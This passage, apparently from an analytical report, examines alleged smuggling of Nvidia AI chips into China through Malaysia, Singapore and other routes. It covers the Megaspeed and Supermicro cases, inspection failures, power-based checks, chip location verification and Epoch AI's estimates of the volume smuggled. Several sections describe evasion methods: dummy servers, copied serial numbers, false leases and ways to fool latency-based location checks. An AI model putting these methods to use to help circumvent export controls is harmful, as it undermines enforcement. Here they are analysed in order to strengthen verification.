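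Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told stakeholders that the men had deceived the company. Supermicro cut ties with all three, Liaw left the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that Supermicro gave only limited help to a separate investigation there, but the company says it has been responsive.

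### Megaspeed's owners and customers

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a Thai newspaper's account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that 7Road sold it five months after the first US chip controls. The buyer was a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, who appears in company records as Huang Le. In November 2023 her company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now chief executive. Four days later Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

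BIS began to require a licence for any buyer with a Chinese parent that same month. A Singaporean owner kept Megaspeed outside the requirement, at least on paper, though nobody has published evidence that Huang sold it for that reason. Accounts of her later role conflict. In a joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describe her as still chief executive when US agents interviewed her in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official she was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she made out.

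At the end of 2023 Megaspeed had 5.7 million dollars in cash. Over the next two years it imported Nvidia hardware worth about 800 times as much. Much of the money seems to have come from customers. Reuters obtained records of 110 internal approvals from 2024 and 2025 for contracts worth 13.3 billion dollars. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek version of the story, describes two large entries involving Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. One is a refundable advance of 2.12 billion dollars for 615 computing systems, and the other is a 1.52 billion dollar order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

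Both entries work out at about 3.45 million dollars a system, which is far too much for an eight-chip server but plausible for a rack of 72 chips. If the 615 systems were such racks, they would have held about 44,000 chips. Apex also lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as security, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), another Reuters story.

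A Chinese internet company that wanted computing power in Malaysia might well have paid a young supplier in advance. But if BIS is right that the 2023 rule already covered indirect Chinese purchasers, Apex's payments matter even if every server stayed in Malaysia. The records do not identify the final users of the computing power or indicate that any hardware went to China. When the Commerce Department put Apex on the Entity List in November 2026, Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted chips.

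ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), a reposted New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed bought most of its first $2 billion of Nvidia products through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Dhar, in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, names the supplier as Aivres Systems and describes its parent as a sanctioned company. The 2023 ownership test applied to the company that received the chips, so a Chinese-owned seller in the United States could supply a Singaporean-owned buyer without triggering it.

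### Reports that count different chips

Most of the public figures on Megaspeed come from press investigations, and they measure different things.

| Report | What it counts | Chips | Value | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, December 2025 | Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia and Indonesia since 2023 | 136,000 | At least $4.6 billion | More than half Blackwell |
| Bloomberg, November 2026 | Gap between Megaspeed's shipments and Nvidia's reports to US authorities | About 50,000 | Not known | Not known |
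| The Information, November 2026 | Chips that a network of companies allegedly moved into China | About 240,000 | At least $7.5 billion | H100, H200 and some A100 |

The 50,000 figure comes from LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the scandal. If Nvidia's reports covered the same 136,000 chips, the company had accounted for about 86,000 of them.

The gap does not prove that 50,000 chips went to China. Megaspeed may have had servers in storage when Nvidia counted, or may have sold some to another company in the region. A machine can also appear twice in customs data, once when it enters Malaysia and again when it enters Indonesia. But double counting would have to affect more than a third of the imports to explain the whole gap.

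The Information's figure is harder to reconcile with the others, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Outlook India. More than half of the chips in Megaspeed's recorded imports were Blackwells, so fewer than 68,000 can have been of the older types that The Information lists. At least 172,000 of its 240,000 chips must therefore have come through other companies, or by routes missing from the Malaysian and Indonesian data. That is possible, because The Information describes a network of companies in China and Singapore that includes Megaspeed and Speedmatrix. The two reports imply similar prices, about $31,000 and $34,000 a chip, so they differ mainly in the number of chips and the models.

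Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, separates what reporters have established from what officials suspect. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed has rented advanced chips to Chinese companies and "may also have" smuggled some into China.

### The data centre in Shanghai

The strongest physical evidence linked to Megaspeed is at the Yangtze River Delta Project, the Shanghai site where a borrower listed Gigabyte's rack as collateral. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a reprint of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the project in 2024 as its largest data centre, without saying which country it was in. It also reports that Shanghai Kezhan, a company active at the site, reported having 32 servers with H200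 chips there, and that 7Road, Megaspeed's original parent, acquired 16.7 per cent of Kezhan in February 2024.

In May 2025 an $11 million shipment was flown from Malaysia to Shanghai, with Kezhan named as the recipient. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", but the tariff code was 8471.50, which covers servers. The shipment held about 42 units at $264,108 each. That price is too high for a storage chassis but close to $270,000, the price of eight chips at the average value of Megaspeed's imports. If the units were eight-chip servers, the shipment held about 340 chips, less than 1% of the 50,000.

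Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site. Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged the rack, said it was one of Megaspeed's service providers and that the two had only ordinary commercial dealings.

Megaspeed says that it complies with US export rules. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed did not disclose how many chips it owned. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country.

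### Nvidia's assurances

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times, found all the chips there and seen no evidence of diversion. It also said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that export rules allowed its cloud services.

But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed six months earlier. According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. Megaspeed then imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg findings reported by Stanciuc. Server makers and resellers sell most of Nvidia's hardware to the final customer, so the list could work only if they followed it too. Some of the later imports may also have been orders already on their way.

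Relations between the two companies were also closer than Nvidia had disclosed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in November 2026 to an affair with Alice Huang. The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called the head of BIS in late summer 2025 to ask about Alice Huang's detention in Singapore. Nvidia says Teter did not know of the affair.

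In the following weeks, BIS staff had to get their chief's approval before contacting Nvidia, and could not mention Megaspeed in outside communications. Nobody has shown that Teter asked for these limits. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it talks to officials to answer their questions and provide information. In late 2025 the Justice Department, which had taken over the criminal case, asked BIS to pause its own work.

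Even after this, Nvidia applied in April 2026 for a licence to sell more than 40,000 H200 chips to New Century Lettall Data Service, a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed and Alice Huang, according to Dhar. Nvidia says the government authorised all its shipments. The company has also set up an export control committee and given Washington the documents it requested about Megaspeed.

### Why inspections found so little

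US officials had doubts about Megaspeed as early as 2024. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes Nvidia products still in their boxes at Sedenak Tech Park, a data-centre park in Johor. A BIS official saw them on a visit in September 2024, according to an Arabic summary of the article, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. The officials worried that Megaspeed could ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no proof. They told Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia about their concerns.

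In June 2025 BIS agents returned with Singaporean police for an on-site check. The joint statement omits what they found and whether they visited the data centres in Malaysia. Most of Megaspeed's hardware was in Malaysia and Indonesia, so a check at a Singapore office would have revealed little about it.

Advance notice of an inspection gives the customer time to prepare. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors do not say how much notice Company-1 had, but Sun and the other broker had enough time to relabel and repack the dummies. An unannounced visit would have been harder to prepare for, but foreign inspectors generally need the host government's consent, and data-centre operators do not usually admit visitors without an appointment.

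Inspectors also rely on the customer's documents because they often have no good list of their own. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS's records add up past shipments and do not show what a site should contain today. Buyers have not normally had to keep inventory logs for BIS, and in the open Southeast Asian countries there were usually no licence applications to compare with. An inspector could count 500 boxes without knowing whether the customer should have had 500 or 2,000.

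Counting boxes and reading labels is weak evidence that the right servers are present, even with a complete list to check against. In December 2024, a year before the Company-1 inspection, a person close to Supermicro said that smugglers copied serial numbers onto other servers when they expected a check. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia*, a Greek article, reports this from coverage by Quartz and The Information. At the US government's request, Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to make spot checks in Southeast Asia. Five smugglers told The Information that Supermicro's recent checks had not caught them.

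Turning the machines on would have exposed the dummies. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, and a running chip can use it to prove its identity, which a sticker cannot do. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, check the labels for tampering, and verify the credentials of their guides. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection of Company-1.

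An inspector could detect a large shortfall by checking a small random sample of servers. If a fifth of a company's servers are missing, about the share that $510 million is of $2.5 billion, the probability that 20 servers chosen at random are all present is about 1 per cent. For Megaspeed's reported gap of 50,000 chips in 136,000, a random sample of ten would give about the same probability. This works only if the inspector chooses the machines from the seller's records, because a customer that chooses which boxes to open can always show 20 real servers.

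Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, starting in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one fleet of 1,056, so removing a few more would be a small burden. But embassy staff would need secure storage and the skill to recognise a replica.

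Companies that inspect their own customers also have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from the sales. Independent auditors would have less reason to overlook a problem, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave it short of resources.

### What 50,000 chips need in electricity

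Investigators can test a buyer's story without finding a single serial number, by asking whether it ever had enough electricity for the servers. Nvidia's own eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts. 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 such servers, which would need 87.5 megawatts before cooling. Other hardware gives results in the same range:

| Hardware | Machines for 50,000 chips | Maximum draw of each | Total |
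|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100 chips | 6,250 | About 10 kW | 63 MW |
| Server with eight B200 chips | 6,250 | About 14 kW | 88 MW |
| Rack with 72 Blackwell chips | About 695 | About 130 kW | 90 MW |

A load of 88 megawatts is about 8 per cent of the data-centre capacity operating in Johor in mid-2026. Running at full power, the servers would use 2,100 megawatt-hours a day, which would cost about $210,000 at ten US cents a kilowatt-hour. Somebody would have signed leases for the halls, and the operators would know about them.

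Bridge Data Centres had earmarked 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). By the same arithmetic, the 136,000 imported chips would need about 204 megawatts if half were in B200 servers and half in H100 servers. Even the 86,000 that Nvidia apparently accounted for would need about 129. Megaspeed must therefore have had much more space elsewhere, or Nvidia counted machines that were not running. Bloomberg had already found that the imports did not match the company's data centres. To establish the size of the shortfall, investigators would need Megaspeed's leases from every operator in Malaysia and Indonesia.

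In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that Zenlayer, a cloud company based in Los Angeles, had replaced Megaspeed for all 68.4 megawatts. If Megaspeed had been running servers in those halls, somebody then had to move them, sell them or hand them over. But the halls may have been partly empty, since an operator can reserve capacity long before a tenant uses it. Nvidia declined to say whether it knew about the change or had visited the site in recent months.

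Supermicro's compliance team seems to have tried a check like this on Company-1, which is why the false leases mattered. At the prices used earlier, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 to 8,900 servers, which would need at least 63 megawatts. The team could have asked the data centre's owner to confirm the leases. An owner with no such tenant would have said so, unless it was part of the scheme.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspection can work even without an exact list. An inspector who expects a very large number of chips and finds a building that could not hold them has good reason to investigate.

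Checking power bills cannot expose a buyer that says its servers are in storage. Company-1 said its servers were in warehouses, so a low power bill would have been consistent with its story.

The check also cannot detect small diversions. The 27 servers in the Earthmade case would have needed about 270 kilowatts, which is less than the normal variation at a large site. It cannot identify which machines are using the power either. A tenant with real customers could run older servers in a hall and send its newest ones to China, and the bill might look much the same. A buyer that had lawfully sold its servers to another company in Malaysia would also fail the check.

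### Checking location from the chip

Location verification would let sellers or BIS check where chips are without visiting them. Operators would place trusted computers, called landmark servers, at known locations. A landmark sends a chip a short message, and the chip replies with an answer that only its own key can produce. The landmark then measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre needs at least one millisecond to reach a chip 100 kilometres away and return. A chip in Johor could answer a landmark in Singapore in about half a millisecond, plus some processing time, while a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A genuine reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and therefore outside China.

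A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may only be congested. Avellar and Grunewald describe ways to interfere with the measurement. An owner can delay replies to hide where a chip is, or use fast private lines to make a distant chip look closer than it would over the ordinary internet, though never closer than the speed of light allows. Someone who takes control of a landmark can falsify the times directly. A dense network of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion, and a register of where each chip should be, would make all of this harder.

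They estimate the cost at under 1 million dollars for the chips' software and between 2.5 and 12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The Apex contracts priced each system at 3.45 million dollars, so even the highest annual figure is less than the cost of four racks.

The method cannot locate a chip that is still in its box, so it would not have found the servers that officials saw at Sedenak in September 2024 or those that Company-1 said it was storing. It would have shown that they were not running where the buyer had said they would be. The Supermicro case suggests why a deadline would help. Prosecutors allege that servers left for China in the spring of 2025, but inspectors were still looking at warehouse boxes that December. If owners had been required to connect their chips within, say, 90 days, BIS would have had a reason to ask to see working machines by the end of the summer. Such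 a rule would need to let honest owners ask for more time if their data halls were late.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location verification in exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Researchers have tested a simple form of location verification on H100 chips. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own software, which it describes as opt-in and which will reportedly be available first on Blackwell chips. Someone diverting chips would have no reason to opt in, and a Blackwell-only version would not cover the H100 and H200 chips that make up most of the hardware in The Information's report.

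## How much went through the region, and why not elsewhere

Researchers estimate the number of AI chips smuggled into China from court papers, press investigations and what dealers in China say they sell. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI in April 2026, is that hardware equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. A total of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

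### How the estimate works

Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling into China, one from hardware that left lawful supply chains abroad and one from sales inside China. The two should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain before it reaches a user in China.

Epoch AI's estimate of diversion starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It omits attempts known to have failed, such as the Thai orders in the Georgia case. Epoch AI then allows for doubt about the two largest cases. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers bought by Supermicro's customer Company-1 reached China, because the indictment says "most of the servers" went there. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's inspectors did not find reached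 China. It also assumes that about 80 per cent of what prosecutors and reporters allege is accurate.

The last step accounts for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about 25 per cent of diverted hardware has been detected, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent (one of its notes gives 10 to 60). It based this partly on studies of detection rates, which are about 25 per cent for tax evasion and about 33 per cent for corporate fraud. Chip smuggling should be easier to detect than many illicit trades, because one arrest can expose years of earlier transactions.

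A rough hand calculation starts with the midpoints for the two big cases, about 106,000 and 55,000 H100-equivalents, and adds 28,000 for the other cases. Eighty per cent of that total is about 152,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25 per cent gives about 600,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, has a median of 530,000. With a detection rate of 10 per cent, the hand calculation gives 1.5 million, and with 80 per cent it gives 190,000. The simulation's range is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

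The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit on sales to 40,000 for the months in 2025 when Washington restricted the H20, because the Financial Times reported that a dealer called Gate of the Era sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. It then adds the estimated 18 per cent of smuggled chips that bypass dealers. The median is 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. This estimate is no more certain than the diversion figure, since the assumed sales per dealer vary by a factor of about sixty.

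### Earlier estimates

Two other groups have published comparable figures. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI converted all the results to H100-equivalents:

| Period | Earlier estimate (90% range) | Epoch AI (90% range) |
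|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips, at about 378,000 and 466,000 for the two years. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were newer models, including many B200s in 2025.

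The three estimates share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its figures for the number of dealers and their sales largely from CNAS. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria also commented on Epoch AI's work. If CNAS misjudged how many dealers there were, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

An early forecast of chip smuggling was far too low. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated that people linked to China could smuggle about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they attempted it on a large scale, with a range from 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 280,000 chips, about fifty times the central forecast and above the top of the range. By 2025, according to The Economist, Grunewald thought smuggled chips had made up between a tenth and a half of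 China's AI training capacity in 2024.

### The region's share of the alleged total

Epoch AI does not break its estimate down by route, but its list of diversion cases allows a rough calculation. The last column below is based on court papers and press reports about each case.

| Case | H100-equivalents alleged | Link to Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's Company-1 | 141,000 | Buyer in the region |
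| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Singapore company importing into Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Aperia | 10,000 | Singapore fraud case; servers went on to Malaysia |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | Singapore fraud case; servers went on to Malaysia |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | Not known |
| "William" | 2,400 | Broker in Malaysia |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | Not known |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | At least one shipment flew through Singapore |
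| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | Forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia |
| Janford Realtor | 126 | Exports through Malaysia and Thailand |
| Shenzhen merchant | 19 | Not known |
| Student courier | 2 | Carried chips through Singapore customs |

Nine of the twelve cases involve the region, and they account for about 273,500 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 97 per cent. Some of these cases are only weakly connected to it. Hao Global's chips, for example, only changed planes in Singapore, according to The Wire China.

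Company-1 and Megaspeed make up 89 per cent of the total, so the result depends heavily on two disputed cases. Without them, the region's share falls to 76 per cent, and the rest consists of three cases whose routes nobody has published.

For Company-1, a stricter count includes only the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents. If Megaspeed is also left out, the region accounts for 88 per cent of a much smaller total. The Financial Times also reported more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips on sale in China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody knows how much of this hardware came from Company-1. If none of it did, and all of it avoided Southeast Asia, the region's share would drop to about half.

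One large case, the Earthmade indictment, is missing because prosecutors announced it after April 2026. It covers $300 million worth of servers, which prosecutors say went through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. At the price of the case's January 2024 order, those servers would hold about 8,500 H100s.

### What later reports on Megaspeed would change

The 240,000 chips alleged in The Information's report of November 2026 would more than double the Megaspeed figure, since most were H100s and H200s, which count as about one H100-equivalent each. Using that number raises the table's total to roughly 410,000 and the region's share to 98 per cent. Leaving Megaspeed out gives a total of about 171,000 and a share of 95 per cent. The choice greatly changes the estimate of how much hardware was smuggled but has little effect on the region's share.

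Taken at face value, The Information's number would also double the hand calculation of total smuggling above, from 600,000 to 1.2 million. But finding a case of that size means less smuggling remains hidden, so the assumed detection rate should rise, offsetting part of the increase.

Some cases may also overlap. A headline on a news aggregator, linked from Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, calls Li Ming a key figure in a Megaspeed smuggling ring. This is weak evidence, but Singapore's home affairs ministry has separately investigated Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, over servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026). If the 240,000 chips include those in the Singapore fraud case, the table counts up to 15,600 H100-equivalents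 twice.

Other evidence suggests a smaller figure. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's contract records do not show hardware reaching China. Washington put the company on the Entity List on 23 November 2026 because of a "significant risk" of its "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing rule does not state that any diversion occurred.

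Megaspeed's accounts fit a rental business better than a smuggling one, at least until the end of 2024. Its assets grew about ninetyfold in a year to almost $3 billion, while its revenue was $294 million, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. Its revenue should have been higher if it had already sold billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. But the sales could have gone through other companies, and much of the hardware arrived in 2025.

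### Which smugglers get caught

The 97 per cent figure covers only discovered cases. If Epoch AI's detection rate is right, about three quarters of the smuggled hardware went undetected, and nobody knows what route it took. The region would still account for half of all smuggling if about a third of the undetected hardware passed through it.

American prosecutors mostly see schemes that involve an American company, whose records and owner are within their reach. The Departments of Commerce and Justice say prosecutors under the current administration have charged seventeen defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations. A Hong Kong trader who bought servers from a Taiwanese dealer and paid in yuan would leave much less evidence in the United States. Singapore's fraud case is an exception, since local police brought it.

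Reporters and researchers also tend to look where records exist and where others have already found something. After trade data drew attention to Malaysia, more people investigated it.

Evidence that starts in China should be less affected by this bias. Bloomberg began with a loan document in Shanghai and traced only one rack, which had a Malaysian buyer. Searches of export records for chips entering China have found small quantities from several countries. All Eyes on Wagner identified six shipments through Vietnam and Malaysia, worth $642,060 in total. In February and March 2025, a Malaysian logistics firm sent two consignments by air to a company with an address in Chengdu. The firm labelled one "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", a product that does not exist, since GeForce is Nvidia's range for gamers. The investigators could not find the Chengdu company or identify the Malaysian supplier.

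### The other routes

Diverters also had options outside Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Aird named ten places through which they expected chips to reach China, six in Southeast Asia (Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam) and four elsewhere (India, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates). They thought real local demand would help most in buying chips unnoticed, followed by weak rule of law, a government neutral or friendly towards China, and many Chinese speakers. For moving the chips, they ranked busy cargo airports and seaports first, then large electronics exports to China.

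Much of this list has held up, but chips still went through Singapore, whose courts and police are among the strictest in Asia. The forecast appeared on 4 October 2023, two weeks before Washington announced that exports to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Vietnam would need licences. The table compares the main routes, and every column except the first contains rough judgements.

| Route | US licence needed, late 2023 to November 2026 | Server trade | Free zones | Trading links with China | Data-centre demand |
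|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Singapore | No | Large | Yes | Strong | Very large |
| Hong Kong | Yes | Large | Free port | Strongest | Moderate |
| Taiwan | No | Largest | Yes | Strong | Moderate |
| Japan | No | Large | Bonded areas | Strong | Large |
| India | No | Growing | Yes | Weaker | Large |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Mostly re-exports | Many | Strong | Large |
| United States | Only to export to restricted places or buyers | Large | Yes | Strong | Largest |
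| Vietnam | Yes | Large | Yes | Strong, with a land border | Small |
| Brazil | No | Mostly domestic | Manaus | Mostly commodities | Growing |

Hong Kong would be the natural place to receive smuggled electronics if US rules did not treat it as part of China. In the known cases, somebody in another country buys the goods, and Hong Kong companies pay for them or receive them on the last flight.

Taiwan is the strongest alternative, since its companies build most of the servers and it has frequent flights to China. Much of the traffic through Southeast Asia starts there, and the Keelung case, over about 50 allegedly misdeclared servers, suggests that some diverters use Taiwan directly. But a Taiwanese server maker checks its customers and knows that a delivery to China needs American permission, so a diverter needs a buyer somewhere else who looks genuine, such as a cloud company in Malaysia.

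Tom's Hardware lists Japan as a reported transit point, along with Taiwan and three Southeast Asian countries. Japan has a large data-centre market and needed no US licence, so a diverter could convincingly claim that the hardware was for use there. But its government has long enforced its own export controls, and no case in Epoch AI's list is known to involve Japan.

India has a documented case comparable in size to the largest American prosecutions other than Supermicro, but the servers went to Russia. The Mumbai pharmaceutical firm reportedly sold more than 1,000 Dell servers with H100 chips there between April and August 2024 (Nover, *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*). At eight chips per server, that would be over 8,000 H100s, about as many as in the Earthmade case. India and Russia trade heavily, while direct passenger flights between India and China, which also carry freight,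 stopped in 2020 and resumed only in October 2025. Some chips did go from India towards China. C4ADS (2026) found shipments through India, and All Eyes on Wagner found that a Mumbai company had supplied A100 chips to Malaysian firms in 2024.

The Gulf had free zones, experience re-exporting goods to Iran and large plans for AI data centres. But exports of controlled AI hardware to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have required licences since November 2023, and no case on the list is known to have gone through either country. Licensing probably helped prevent diversion, because Gulf buyers were mostly large state-backed companies whose imports Washington negotiated with their governments. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule adds a separate licence requirement for the Emirates but exempts deals involving only approved companies.

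A diverter in the United States can buy servers without an export licence, as long as the seller believes they will stay in the country. To ship them directly to China, the diverter needs a licence or has to lie to American customs about the destination. Earthmade and ALX Solutions were both near Los Angeles, which has direct flights to China, yet both allegedly sent their servers to Malaysia or Singapore first. A dealer could ship to a country where American officials expected no licence by paying for a second flight, which adds about $1,300 to the cost of a $282,000 server.

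### Vietnam, where a licence was required

Restricted chips still passed through Vietnam in 2024, after the licence requirement took effect. All Eyes on Wagner traced the country's A100 chips to Nvidia's Singapore branch, by way of Taiwan. If the 24 that Etron Vietnam sent on to Hong Kong arrived in Vietnam after November 2023, someone either obtained a licence despite the company's apparent Chinese parent or shipped them without one. A licence requirement works only if the seller applies and the people checking know who owns the buyer.

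The known quantities are small. Twenty-four A100s are equivalent to about eight H100s. The 50 shipments C4ADS found passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were together worth about a twentieth of the value Epoch AI gives for Aperia alone.

Vietnam has much of what a diverter needs. It borders China, has Chinese-owned electronics factories, and trades billions of dollars' worth of computer parts with its neighbours. But it has few large AI data centres, so few companies there could have explained an order for a thousand servers. Such an order would also have required a licence application naming the user. These two obstacles may each have kept out large schemes, but one country's example isn't enough to tell which mattered more. Large schemes might also have gone unnoticed, since trucks can cross the land border and American prosecutors have little reach there.

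### Brazil, where none was

For three years, Brazil could receive AI chips without a US licence, as Malaysia could, and Washington now requires licences for both. According to The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026), the BIS press release gives no figure for the chips or customers affected and does not name the five countries, which are listed in the rule itself. None of the cases on Epoch AI's list is known to involve Brazil, so the lack of a licence requirement was apparently not enough to attract the trade.

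Taxes explain better than distance why Brazil did not become a similar conduit. Brazil never joined the 1996 agreement on duty-free computers, so an importer who cannot use a free zone or a special tax scheme pays heavily. Freight is a small expense by comparison. Even at twenty dollars a kilogram, flying a 130-kilogram server from São Paulo to China would cost $2,600, less than 1 per cent of the server's price. Servers flown from Brazil to China would also stand out, because Brazil sells China mainly soya, iron ore and oil and buys electronics in return, whereas Malaysia sends computer equipment to China every day.

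BIS may be more worried about future diversion than past diversion. If the four Southeast Asian countries become harder to use, diverters may move elsewhere, possibly to Brazil, where the data-centre industry is growing. ByteDance announced a large TikTok data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará in 2025, though part of its work may fall outside the rule, which exempts commercial recommender systems such as those that choose videos for social media users. But buyers with no Chinese parent company still need no licence in India, the Philippines or Mexico, and India has a record of diversion. BIS's choice of countries is therefore poor evidence of where smuggling has taken place.

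### What the sceptics said, and what came out later

Jensen Huang's general remark that there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, which the Bangkok Post reported in July 2025, was too strong. Singapore had already charged three men with fraud over servers sent to Malaysia, and in June Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Huang could fairly have said that nobody had proved large-scale diversion, because at that point nobody had been convicted over the large server cases and much of the reporting relied on anonymous dealers.

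The evidence has grown since then. Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, and the contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty over the servers sold to Company-1. The Shanghai loan documents listed the kind of heavy rack that Huang had thought too large to smuggle. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over his relationship with Alice Huang, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, according to AsiaOne. The affair explains why people now doubt the company's assurances, but it is not evidence that chips reached China.

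An early Malaysian investigation into how servers bound for Singapore had ended up in Malaysia also found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced semiconductors, The Standard reports. That finding could have been correct even if the servers later went to China, because until the permit rule of July 2025, a trader who declared the goods honestly and sent them on was probably breaking American law but not Malaysian law. The five smuggling cases that customs officials announced in 2026 all came after that rule.

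Those seizures give the sceptics a reasonable argument. The 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would be worth about $8.7 billion at $31,000 each, roughly the price Megaspeed paid. Malaysia's known seizures in 2026 come to less than 0.3 per cent of that. Either customs catches almost nothing or the trade is much smaller than the estimate. Poor detection is a more plausible explanation for 2024 and 2025, when Malaysian officers had little or no legal reason to look for AI servers. It will become less convincing if they keep looking and the seizures stay small.

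Most of the allegations about hardware also remain unproven. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports to China, and prosecutors have not charged it. The guilty pleas in the Hao Global case cover only 1,776 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list.

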